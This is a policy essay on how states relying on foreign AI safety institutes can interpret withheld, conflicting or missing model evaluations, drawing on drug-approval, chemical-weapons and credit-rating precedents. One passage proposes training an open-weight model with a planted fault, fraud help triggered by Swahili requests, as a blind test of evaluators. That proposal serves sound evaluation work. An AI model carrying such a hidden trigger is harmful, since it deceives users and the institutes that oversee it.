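Another remedy is to let a third party hold the questions and run the test. The Canadian post suggests impartial organisations, and counts the Network's members among them. Even if those members treat companies impartially, their governments sometimes favour one country over another. For PortBench, a relying state should prefer a holder whose government has little stake in the contest between American and Chinese models. That institute could run V4 Pro on its own servers without sending the tasks to anyone else. To test GPT-5.5, it would have to send them to an outside service, but CAISI has already done that.

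MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes an American scheme, begun in July 2026, in which organisations submit private datasets to NIST and get back the scores of leading models. The first tests are for models that handle images as well as text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. A university in a relying state could perhaps use the scheme to test models on its own questions without revealing those questions to developers. But NIST, which houses CAISI, would run the tests, so the scheme offers little protection against American bias.

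Cryptography and special hardware might eventually reduce the need for a trusted holder. The problem, which Bucknall and colleagues define as one of mutual privacy, is that the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need the model's weights, while the developer may want to see the test questions before it accepts a bad score.

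One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can run one side's private model on the other's private questions without either side seeing what the other supplied. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before people can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for instance, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

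If these tools worked well, CAISI could prove to a relying state that a particular model had scored 44% on a particular file of tasks. This would rule out an invented score, but it wouldn't show that the tasks were fair or that the staff had worked equally hard on each model's prompts. A state that doubts either could ask to send a specialist for a week to watch PortBench run and read some of the tasks and transcripts, on condition that she copies nothing.

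## Which hedges can bring out a finding that a home state withholds?

A specialist can ask to watch a test only if she knows it is taking place. Nobody can count the findings that governments have kept secret, so the evidence on withholding comes from cases that somebody revealed, and those may not be typical.

### Known cases of withholding and delay

In autumn 2024, outside researchers attacked AI systems in an exercise for NIST and wrote a report on the weaknesses they found. NIST never published it, according to *unofficial publication* (2025), a blog post by one of the participants. Several people told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult"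 even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

The eight-month delay to the DeepSeek-R1 results began soon afterwards. A former State Department official who saw the delay first-hand described it in Just Security and blamed it on indecision. This is one person's account, though, and the official was arguing for more public testing of Chinese models.

The June 2026 halt is the most serious case, and the accounts of it come from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out an executive order that President Trump had just signed. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The Journal's sources described worries about national security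 and a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials were annoyed that the order seemed to give CAISI's work to a new group.

The halt must have been partial or brief, because CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, on 23 July. After that, the assessments seem to have stopped. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described the renamed centre, CAISSI, as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre.

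CAISSI still publishes on methods, so "research" is too broad a term. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft in late November. ("SI" is the administration's term for AI, and uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could do alone.) In October, Scale AI also reported results for the chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISSI. FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 models and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. So a relying state can still learn how American officials think models should be tested, but it gets few of their verdicts on particular models.

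Members of Congress from both parties have objected. In June, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", partly because its reports had shown how Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary to explain the halt (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna's letter cites the Journal and Transformer, so it doesn't independently confirm what they reported. It also describes the departure of CAISI's director, Chris Fall, as a resignation in one paragraph and as a removal by the White House in another.

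Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its tests of Chinese models for propaganda. Readers can confirm this from the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which omit them. The executive order can't be the original reason, because the V4 Pro report came out on 1 May, a month before the order. The AI Action Plan requires CAISI to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", and CAISI hasn't publicly explained why it stopped.

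| Findings | What happened | How outsiders know | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems for NIST, 2024 | never published | a participant, unnamed sources | domestic politics |
| British biology tests, 2024 | withheld | the institute disclosed it | caution about weapons |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | about eight months late | a former official | indecision |
| Chinese models' propaganda scores, 2026 | missing from two reports | earlier reports had them | unknown |
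| CAISI's model assessments, 2026 | halt in June, two reports in July, then apparently none | unnamed sources, gap in publications | security worries, rivalry between offices |

None of these is a clear case of strategic withholding. That is only mildly reassuring, because a government that withheld findings competently would leave little evidence. Outsiders learned of three of the American cases because people who were involved, or who knew those involved, chose to talk. As far as the public record shows, no foreign institute, joint test or seconded employee revealed any of them.

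The June order has also made strategic withholding easier. According to the Office of Senator Budd, the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says CISA has lost a third of its staff, which may leave the NSA with more of the work. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it might have to choose between warning another country about a flaw and exploiting it.

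### Why silence is hard to read

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied what buyers should conclude when a seller says nothing. They found that sellers end up revealing almost everything if buyers know that the sellers know how good their product is and can prove it.

Suppose Northland's institute grades one of its country's models from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous), with all five grades equally likely, and everyone knows it has finished. The institute wants foreign buyers to think the model is safe. It can withhold the grade but can't fake it. If it never published, buyers would assume the average grade, 3, so it gains by publishing a 1 or a 2. Silence then means a 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so it also gains by publishing a 3. That leaves 4 and 5, which average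 4.5, so it publishes a 4 as well. It stays silent only about a 5, so buyers can infer a 5 from its silence.

An institute's silence suggests a bad finding only if everyone knows that the institute ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered investors who can't tell whether a company's managers have any news. Managers with bad news can then keep quiet and be mistaken for managers with none. Like those investors, a relying state usually can't tell whether there is a finding to disclose.

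Suppose 20 of every 100 Northland models are dangerous, and Northland's institute tests half of the models, chosen without regard to danger. Its tests are always right, but it publishes a result only when it finds the model safe.

| Out of 100 models | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, result published | 40 | 0 |
| Tested, result withheld | 0 | 10 |
| Not tested | 40 | 10 |

The institute says nothing about 60 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Its silence about a model should therefore raise officials' estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 33%. The estimate should rise to 100% if they know that the institute tested the model, and stay at 20% if they know that it didn't.

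The estimate also depends on what share of models the institute tests. If it tested only 10%, silence would raise the estimate to 22%, because silence would usually mean that the model hadn't been tested. If it tested 90%, silence would raise the estimate to 71%.

An American model from a leading company probably belongs near the high end of that range. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models before public release* reports that all five major American developers now give CAISI early access. But CAISI keeps most of its results on American models private, good or bad, so foreign officials can't conclude that a model is dangerous because it has no CAISI report. If the institute in the example published only half of its good results, a model it had tested but not reported on would have a 33% chance of being dangerous, rather than 100%. If it published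 no results at all, officials could learn nothing from a missing report.

A government that wants to hide one bad finding therefore does better to withhold all its findings than to withhold only that one. For the same reason, a blanket halt on publication can harm a relying state more than the occasional suppressed report, though the halt may have an innocent motive.

Officials also need to know which results the home state would consider good. If CAISI tests a Chinese model and says nothing, the US government might be hiding that the model did well. A foreign official who had learned of the DeepSeek-R1 test in February 2025 could have reasoned this way and wrongly concluded that R1 had done well. The findings were unflattering, and the department hadn't made up its mind. Grossman's and Milgrom's arguments assume that whoever holds the information acts on its interests, but government departments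 don't always manage to.

### What a second institute adds

Theory suggests adding a second source that doesn't share the first one's reasons to withhold findings. Suppose a second institute, in another country, tests half of Northland's models and publishes every result. It finds 10 of the 20 dangerous ones, so the chance that a model is dangerous and nobody has revealed it falls from 20% to 10%.

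The second institute helps only when it publishes something. When both institutes are silent about a model, the estimate is still 33%, because the second institute is equally likely to skip safe and dangerous models. A relying state with two sources will face silence less often, but it shouldn't treat silence from both as stronger evidence of safety than silence from one.

Each additional institute halves the risk again if its chance of testing a model is independent of the others'. The table compares this with two worse cases. In the first, all the foreign institutes depend on the same developer, which gives access to all of them half the time and to none of them otherwise. In the second, Northland's government blocks foreign access to every model that its own institute has found dangerous.

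| Foreign institutes | Independent | Same developer decides | Home government blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 10% | 11.3% |

The second and third institutes add nothing when one developer decides whether they all get access. When the home government blocks access, foreign institutes can still find the dangers that Northland's institute missed, but not the 10% that it knows about and is hiding, which are the ones a relying state most wants to hear about.

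### Who decides which institutes can look

For unreleased models, the real world is closer to the two right-hand columns than to the first, because developers give access voluntarily. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*, reported that eight developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let the British institute test their models before launch, but that the institute then had trouble getting access. When a developer cooperates, the institute can see a lot. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it gave British testers models with the guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and internal policy guidance.

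Hemmadi also reported that leading companies wanted the institutes to work together so that they wouldn't have to submit their models to every institute. A Cohere executive suggested that governments could reduce duplication by recognising one another's assessments. This would save money, especially for small companies. But duplication protects a relying state against withholding. If ten governments accept one institute's assessment of a model, all ten depend on that institute's government to release the findings.

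Home governments can also restrict access. Besides the temporary hold on British testing, the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. Foreign officials could see from the controls that something had worried the US government, but not what CAISI had found.

An agreement to share findings can also reduce the number of independent sources. The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. If CAISI told AISI in confidence about a dangerous flaw, AISI probably couldn't publish it. If AISI's own staff later found the same flaw, publishing their work might look like a breach of confidence. Britain would be safer for knowing about the flaw, but Kenya might be less likely to hear of it than if CAISI had not told AISI.

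A developer sometimes publishes an institute's findings when the institute doesn't. Transformer found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's document on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, but none from CAISI. Officials in other countries can use these documents as a partial record of government testing. However, the developer decides what to include, and has little reason to include a flaw it hasn't fixed.

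It would also help if institutes announced when they couldn't get access to a model, as AISI did in its letter about Mythos 5.1. Where a government blocks only the models it knows to be dangerous, as in the last column of the table, a refusal would reveal that the model is dangerous. In practice, companies and governments refuse access for many reasons, so one refusal is weak evidence of danger. But after an announcement, other states would at least know that AISI's silence about the model doesn't mean AISI tested it and found nothing.

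### What the two main institutes have been advised to share

At the Network's first meeting, members committed to share results of their domestic evaluations with one another "as appropriate". The Network therefore looks like a natural channel for findings that institutes can't publish. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what is appropriate, but it would keep most early warnings out of the Network.

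Under the framework, the institutes ask two questions about any information that might be worth sharing. Could it include a company's secrets? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or harm national security? If both answers are "no", the institutes should share it. If either is "yes", they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither is "yes" but at least one is "unclear", they should decide case by case.

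| Advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share | testing software, standards for tests and for managing risk, definitions of AI incidents, lessons from running an institute |
| Decide case by case | early research, detailed test methods, risk forecasts, test results once the model is out |
| Don't share with the Network for now | test results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on developers |

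Thurnherr gives two main reasons for not sharing results before release. The American and British institutes depend on developers' goodwill, and a company whose secrets leaked through the Network might stop cooperating. Leaked results could also show rival states or criminals which capabilities are worth pursuing. Both worries are reasonable, and the chance of a leak grows with every recipient.

But the framework starts from the interests of Britain and the United States. It counts other states' trust as a benefit, since they may cooperate more if the two institutes are open with them, but it leaves out the harm those states might suffer from not knowing about a withheld finding. The information it would share freely helps a government run its own tests. A government that can't run tests can use little of that information, and the findings it needs are in the other two rows.

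The arrangement also favours close allies. London might privately share a finding with Australia but not with Kenya. Brazil, which is outside the Network, wouldn't even get what the institutes share by default.

The restriction on results before release may matter more if it lasts longer than a few weeks. The executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But the wider release can come much later than a model's first use. For example, Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected companies and organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. During that time, a country with vulnerable software could be at risk from a leak or misuse of a model that its own officials couldn't test.

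An institute could share less detail, as Thurnherr suggests for reports of cyberattacks on developers. Northland's institute could tell the relying state to take a certain type of power station controller off the internet, without naming the AI model or describing the flaw. This would reveal no company secrets and give attackers much less help than the full result. I would add a third question to the framework: could another state prevent serious harm if it knew? If so, the institute wouldn't have to hand over the full result, but it should have to send a warning or explain in writing why it can't.

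According to the paper, the advice would probably change if institutes gained the power to make companies share information, because the institutes would then depend less on developers' goodwill. One member of the Network now has such a power.

### The EU's power to evaluate models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether the model complies with the Act. It may also evaluate one to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger from the most capable models that is large enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,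 whichever is higher.

Neither CAISI nor AISI has a power comparable to the AI Office's. This power makes the AI Office less dependent on developers' goodwill, which moves the EU from the "same developer decides" column of the table towards the "independent" one. The EU also hosts fewer leading developers than the United States, so it has less commercial reason to hide an American model's dangers. It may still have diplomatic reasons, because a damaging report could start a trade dispute.

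But the power applies only to models on the EU market. A developer can release a model elsewhere first, and a home government can use export controls to keep it from leaving the country. The AI Office would have difficulty evaluating a model like Mythos 5.1 that nobody outside the United States could use.

A state outside the EU can't count on hearing the results. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluations, and it protects trade secrets and other confidential information obtained during them. If the AI Office tested half of all models and told outsiders the results for half of those, the chance of an undisclosed danger would fall from 20% to 10% for the EU, but only to 15% for everyone else.

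Outsiders can learn more in two ways. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which other countries would probably notice. The Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. A relying state could ask for such an arrangement before it needs one. It would have to name a regulator that could keep the information secure, which is cheaper than building an institute. The Commission would still decide case by case what to pass on.

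### A public register of tests

Outsiders could interpret an institute's silence more easily if they knew which tests it had run. The institute could list each test in a public register on the day the test starts, then record whether it published the result, withheld it or abandoned the test. This differs from preregistration, which an institute can do in private.

In the earlier example, officials faced 60 models with no published result, each with a 33% chance of being dangerous. A register would separate these into 50 untested models, each with a 20% chance of being dangerous, and 10 tested models, all of them dangerous. Real cases would be less clear, because institutes also abandon tests for mundane reasons. If a quarter of the good results also went unpublished, a tested model with no published result would have a 50% chance of being dangerous, which would still justify a phone call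 to the institute.

Medicine has good evidence that a list of tests can expose missing results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared medical journals with the American drug regulator's records of 74 trials. The journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator judged positive. Of the 36 others, 22 had never appeared and 11 had appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. Doctors who read only the journals would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded.

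CAISI has never had a public register, but in May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* gave a total of more than 40 completed evaluations. Readers could at least work out from this that most of the results had not been published. The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website the same month, and unnamed sources told the Journal that the White House had ordered the removal. Copies survive on other sites.

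Some details have to be kept out of a register. Developers don't want competitors to know about unreleased models, so the institute could list each model under a code and reveal its name on release. The institute should also describe the subject of each test broadly, since "cyberattacks" reveals much less than "power station controllers". Some tests would probably still be left off the list, because CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments and an intelligence service is unlikely to let an institute announce work done there.

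A register could also discourage testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller who must disclose test results may decide not to test at all. An institute that feared embarrassing its government could likewise skip the most awkward tests. A relying state would at least see from the register that those tests were missing and could ask another institute to run them.

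Governments may well refuse to keep a register. But a developer knows which governments it gave early access to, so a relying state that buys a closed model could make the developer list those governments' tests in the contract, with their dates and whether the results are public. The developer might not know about tests of the finished product, and the law might forbid it to mention classified ones. It could still say whether its list was complete, and if it refused, the state would learn of that refusal before signing.

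### Deadlines for publication

A deadline would deal with results that an institute has finished but not released. A rule could require the institute to publish within 90 days of finishing a test or of the model's release, whichever is later, unless a named official signs a refusal and gives a general reason. Under this rule, if officials had made no decision, the DeepSeek-R1 findings would have come out around the end of April 2025, five months earlier than they did.

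A deadline would do less against strategic withholding, because a government that is determined to hide a result will sign the refusal. But outsiders would then know that the result existed and who withheld it. The home state's legislators and journalists could question that person, as Budd and Khanna tried to do without knowing which reports were missing.

Deadlines also need enforcement. American law requires many clinical trials to report results within a year of finishing and allows fines for those that don't. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that of 4,209 trials due to report, only 41% had done so on time and 64% had reported at all. AI institutes would probably do no better under a voluntary promise, though they run far fewer tests, so a missed deadline would be easier to notice.

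A freedom-of-information request can sometimes bring out documents that a government hasn't released. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* reported on 10 September 2026 that the White House still hadn't released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Five days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the campaign group Protect Democracy had obtained 132 pages of records through a request and a lawsuit, but he described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

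People outside the United States can file such requests too, so a university or newspaper in a relying state could ask NIST for a missing assessment. The government can refuse to release classified material or trade secrets, and the law bars American intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign governments. NIST isn't an intelligence agency, so a request about a test that CAISI ran has a better chance than one about a test that the NSA ran. Naming the document also helps, which is easier if the institute has listed the test in a register.

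## What should a state do when its sources agree, disagree or say nothing?

A ministry that wants to use a model can rarely wait for a foreign government to release a missing report, so its officials have to decide with the findings they have. The decision will be easier to defend if they choose a rule for combining findings before seeing any. Regulators and banks already use such rules for foreign drug approvals, chemical analyses and credit ratings.

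### Two approvals for a new medicine

Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) often has to decide on medicines that larger regulators have already assessed. Under HSA's *Verification evaluation route for new drug application*, a new medicine can get a shorter review if at least two of HSA's reference agencies have approved it. HSA's *Evaluation Routes* lists six reference agencies, from the US, the EU, Britain, Canada, Switzerland and Australia. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), HSA aims to finish this review in 60–120 working days, compared with 180–240 days for a medicine with only one foreign approval and 270 for a medicine with none.

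Both approvals must follow a complete, independent scientific assessment, so an approval doesn't count if the agency just accepted another's verdict. A medicine also doesn't qualify if any drug regulator has rejected it over safety or efficacy. This stops a company from collecting two approvals and keeping quiet about a refusal.

The company must also hand over one agency's full, unedited assessment reports, including the agency's review of the company's answers to its questions. If the company can't do this, it should withdraw, forfeiting the fees it has paid, and apply again through the slower route.

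The rule protects Singapore better against one agency's carelessness than against shared bias. All six agencies belong to the United States or to governments friendly with it, and the published criteria don't stop a Swiss company from using the Swiss agency as one of its two. The rule also delays good medicines that have only one approval by months. HSA still needs experts who can read the reports and assess some products themselves, such as vaccines, because local diseases or medical practice can change the balance of benefit and risk.

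### Split samples and blind tests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. The inspected country keeps one, the inspectors use two on site, and five remain for outside laboratories. If the OPCW needs outside analysis, at least two laboratories must do it, which guards against a mistake or a lie by one of them.

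Many of these laboratories belong to armies or defence ministries, some in rival countries. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan. To stay on the list, they take regular tests on samples whose contents the organisers know. According to slides by Atas, a laboratory gets a B if it misses one chemical, a C if it finds more than half and a D if it finds fewer. It needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. In March 2026, four laboratories were under suspension, presumably the ones in India, Japan, Poland and Romania with a C or D among their recent grades.

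The OPCW publishes each laboratory's grades by name. Doing the same would have made the Network's joint exercises much more useful. However, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation doesn't reveal which laboratories analysed which real samples. This secrecy may protect the laboratories from pressure, but it stops outsiders from checking whether a country's sample went to laboratories in friendly countries.

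Laboratories are tested even when they analyse real samples. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, describes a set of three unmarked containers that hold the real sample, a control and a blank. A laboratory that reported nerve agent in the blank would be caught making a false report. It could more easily leave a chemical out of its report, but the other laboratory would probably find it.

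All this is expensive. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that Livermore's chemists have 15 days to analyse six samples in each year's test, and a new laboratory needs years of investment before it can pass. The OPCW helps by pairing laboratories so they can exchange staff.

An AI equivalent would use a model with faults that the organisers had planted. A university could train an open-weight model to help with fraud whenever a request is in Swahili. It would send an institute three unlabelled versions: the altered model, the original, and one with a fault that any competent tester should notice. The marking would have to be different because OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* treats the analysis as mainly a question of which chemicals are present, whereas AI testers report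 percentages. The organisers would have to decide how large an error to accept.

This would test competence. To test for home-state bias, the university could send the institute two identical copies of the model and say that one came from a company in the institute's own country and the other from a foreign rival. Suppose there are 156 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the model has a 50% chance of success per attempt on half the tasks and gets the same result every time on the rest. Chance would then typically separate the two scores by only 1.3 percentage points. A gap of 6 points would be very hard to explain innocently.

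Experienced testers might recognise a well-known model, and institutes would resent being tricked. It would be better to have an institute agree that some of the models it receives over the next year will be tests, without telling it which ones. The institute would then have a reason to be careful with all of them.

### When credit ratings differ

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has a rule for sources that disagree. A bank needs more capital to cover riskier loans, and in many countries it can use ratings from outside agencies to judge the risk. Regulators translate each rating into a risk weight, the percentage of the loan that counts when they calculate how much capital the bank needs. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* sets out which weight to use:

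| Risk weights from the ratings | Weight the bank must use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 50%, 100% | 100% |
| 20%, 50%, 100% | 50% |
| 20%, 20%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 20% |

When a bank has two credit ratings, it uses the more cautious one. With three or more, it uses the higher of the two lowest risk weights, so one lenient agency can't decide the result, but two can, even against three others. If a relying state applied this rule to AI institutes, any two allied institutes could secure a lenient result even if all the others disagreed.

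Banks also have a reason to seek another rating. Fitch Ratings, which sells ratings, gives the example of a company that two agencies rate A- and a third rates BBB+. A bank that has chosen all three agencies can use the A-, but a bank that has chosen only the third agency and one of the other two must use the BBB+. To limit such shopping, the Basel Committee forbids banks to pick whichever agency gives the highest rating for each loan. A ministry could shop for AI reports in the same way if nobody had listed in advance which institutes it would use.

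Under the rules, agencies also shouldn't postpone or withhold a rating because of its possible economic or political consequences. CAISI would have trouble meeting this standard, given its duty to promote American technology and the reported White House order to stop publishing. AISI also answers to a government. A state that applied the standard strictly might have no government institutes left to rely on, so it makes more sense to use the standard to decide how much weight to give each one.

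This rule mainly hurts borrowers, who may pay more because one agency was too pessimistic. But a small country can adopt it with little work. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Multiple Assessments* copies it in two short paragraphs. Relying states could likewise share one rule for AI reports instead of each inventing its own.

### Which mistake is worse?

The OPCW and the Basel Committee both want more than one opinion, but they guard against opposite mistakes. The OPCW worries most about reporting a banned chemical that isn't there, because a false accusation could cause an international crisis. The Basel Committee's rule for differing credit ratings guards against treating a bad loan as a good one.

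Suppose that two independent institutes each raise a false alarm about 10% of safe models and miss 20% of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|
| one institute decides | 10% | 20% |
| block if either raises an alarm | 19% | 4% |
| block only if both do | 1% | 36% |

Taking the more cautious finding makes sense when a dangerous model would do much more harm than a delay. But it also lets any source block a model, so a national institute could keep a foreign competitor's model out of the country by publishing an alarming finding. Such a finding should therefore lead to temporary restrictions while it is checked. If the institute won't release enough evidence for anyone to check it, the restrictions should lapse after a fixed time, say 60 days.

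### Where AI is different

A medicine changes little after approval, whereas a developer can update a hosted AI model overnight without seeking approval. HSA's *New initiatives for registration of therapeutic products* allows later changes to a medicine through the verification route only if they are identical to ones that a reference agency has approved.

Under the Basel rules, a good rating on a company's short-term debt applies only to that debt, but a very bad one (a risk weight of 150%) extends to all the company's unrated debt. A state could treat findings about AI models the same way. A good finding would cover only the version that the institute tested, while a bad one would also cover later versions until somebody retested them.

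Access to closed models is a harder problem. Few AI institutes get to test one before release, so a state that insisted on two full reports might have to reject nearly every new closed model. HSA can expect two assessments of most important medicines because drug companies can't sell without approval and so apply to several regulators. Open-weight models don't raise the same access problem, since they are even easier to share than a chemical sample.

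### A helpline in Lakeland

Lakeland is an invented state with three AI specialists. Its health ministry runs a text helpline for pregnant women and wants to use a Northland company's model to answer their texts. The specialists read reports from the institutes of Northland, its ally Westland, and Midland, which has no large developer and is not allied with either country.

The French institute, INESIA, advised evaluators with few resources to begin with the decision. As AISI summarises this advice, they should ask what the decision is, who will make it and which results would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those show something. The specialists settle on one question, how often the model fails to send a woman with danger signs to a nurse, and decide what they will do with the answer:

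| Emergencies missed | Decision |
|---|---|
| up to 5% | the model replies, and nurses check a sample |
| 5–15% | the model drafts, and a nurse approves every reply |
| over 15% | the ministry doesn't use the model |

Even if all three institutes could measure this, they would be testing the model, whereas the women will be using a helpline with its own instructions and filters. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing the whole application because that is what people use. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) reports that officials at a 2026 United Nations summit had similar worries and asked how to evaluate what a tool does instead of AI in general.

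The specialists can test the helpline themselves. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* describes how evaluators write an ideal reply to each typical message and score the model's reply against it. In one example, a pregnant woman has had a headache and vomiting since the day before and can't see properly. The model replies that these can be danger signs and connects her to a nurse. The reply scores 5 for relevance, 4 for empathy and 5 for completeness, or 93% overall.

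Lakeland shouldn't rely on that overall score. A kind, relevant reply that doesn't mention the nurse might get 5, 5 and 1, which is still 73%. The specialists therefore count missed emergencies separately.

#### If the institutes agree

Northland's and Westland's institutes each report that the model missed 4% of emergencies, and Midland's reports 5%. The specialists first check that all three tested the version on sale and that they didn't all use the same questions. If all three used the same questions, their agreement shows only that the test gives similar results when different teams run it.

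Lakeland's midwives then write 100 emergency messages in the local language, and the specialists approve the model if it misses no more than 10. This test is too small to confirm a miss rate of 5%, but it should catch a serious local problem. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would fail about 1% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 15% would pass about 10% of the time.

If Midland had published nothing, Northland and Westland alone would satisfy a rule like Singapore's. But Lakeland counts the two allies as one source, so a nurse would have to approve every reply until a source with different interests confirmed the result.

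#### If they disagree

Now suppose Northland's institute reports 4%, Westland's 5% and Midland's 12%. The median and the Basel rule both give 5%. But Lakeland counts the allies as one source, so it has two sources and uses the higher figure, 12%. A nurse approves every reply while the specialists investigate.

The specialists first look for an innocent explanation, such as the institutes having tested different versions of the model or used different prompts. They also send each institute the others' reports and ask for a written reply. AISI reports that the Network's members agree evaluators should check results even when resources are limited, for instance by reading transcripts. The specialists ask Midland for the transcripts of the emergencies it says the model missed.

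If that doesn't settle it, they test the model on 200 messages of their own. They side with the allies if the model misses 16 or fewer and with Midland if it misses more. If the true figure is either 5% or 12%, this rule gives the wrong answer at most about one time in twenty. If Midland is right, the nurses stay, and Lakeland gives less weight to Northland's and Westland's next reports on Northland models.

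If the 12% figure had come from Southland, Northland's rival, Lakeland would take the same precautions. But it would drop them after 60 days if Southland refused to release its transcripts and Lakeland's own test found nothing wrong.

#### If they say nothing

The specialists write to all three institutes and ask whether they tested the model and whether they are holding back any results. They also ask the company, because institutes often send developers their findings. Lakeland's contract, which follows Singapore's example, requires the company either to hand over every government report it has received or to accept the slower route.

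They also need a default for when their sources say nothing. The Basel rules give a loan to an unrated borrower a fixed risk weight, which is higher than the weight for a good rating but no higher than the weight for a bad one. Lakeland's default is the middle row of its table, in which a nurse approves every reply, and it applies only if the model passes the 100-message test. But a company that expected a bad finding would prefer this default to publication, so Lakeland needs a different rule for results that it knows exist but hasn't seen.

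| What the specialists learn | Decision |
|---|---|
| nobody tested the model | a nurse approves every reply |
| the institutes won't say whether they tested it | the same, for six months at most |
| an institute tested it and is withholding the result | no use until the institute or the company explains why |

The rule in the last row will sometimes be unfair. Northland might withhold a result for reasons that have nothing to do with pregnant women, and the company might not be allowed to explain. If Midland's staff had seen the result in confidence, an assurance from Midland could be enough to lift the ban.

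Lakeland's own test also can't find a danger that nobody in Lakeland has thought of. So while the institutes are silent, the ministry should keep the model away from patient records and other government computers to limit the damage an unknown fault could do.

### What this costs Lakeland

The disputed case would probably take a specialist about 15 working days: three for reading, one for letters, five for writing messages and ideal replies with the midwives, four for scoring and two for writing up. If the three specialists spent half their year on such decisions, they could make about 22.

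A state can save time by stopping its tests early. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk by a RAND researcher, describes a ladder of tests that become more realistic and more expensive towards the top. In Lakeland, tests with typed messages are near the bottom and a supervised trial with real patients is near the top. Most models won't need the trial. Blind tests of the institutes would be too expensive for Lakeland alone, but several states that rely on the institutes could together pay a university to run them.

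### Delay also does harm

Cautious rules can keep useful systems from people who need them. Suppose Lakeland's nurses are so busy that 30% of emergency messages get no answer in time. If the helpline gets 1,000 emergencies a month, nurses miss 300 of them, while a model that missed 12% would miss 120. Each month of delay would leave 180 more women without timely help. Even the 15% limit may be too strict, because a model could exceed it and still miss fewer emergencies than the nurses do.

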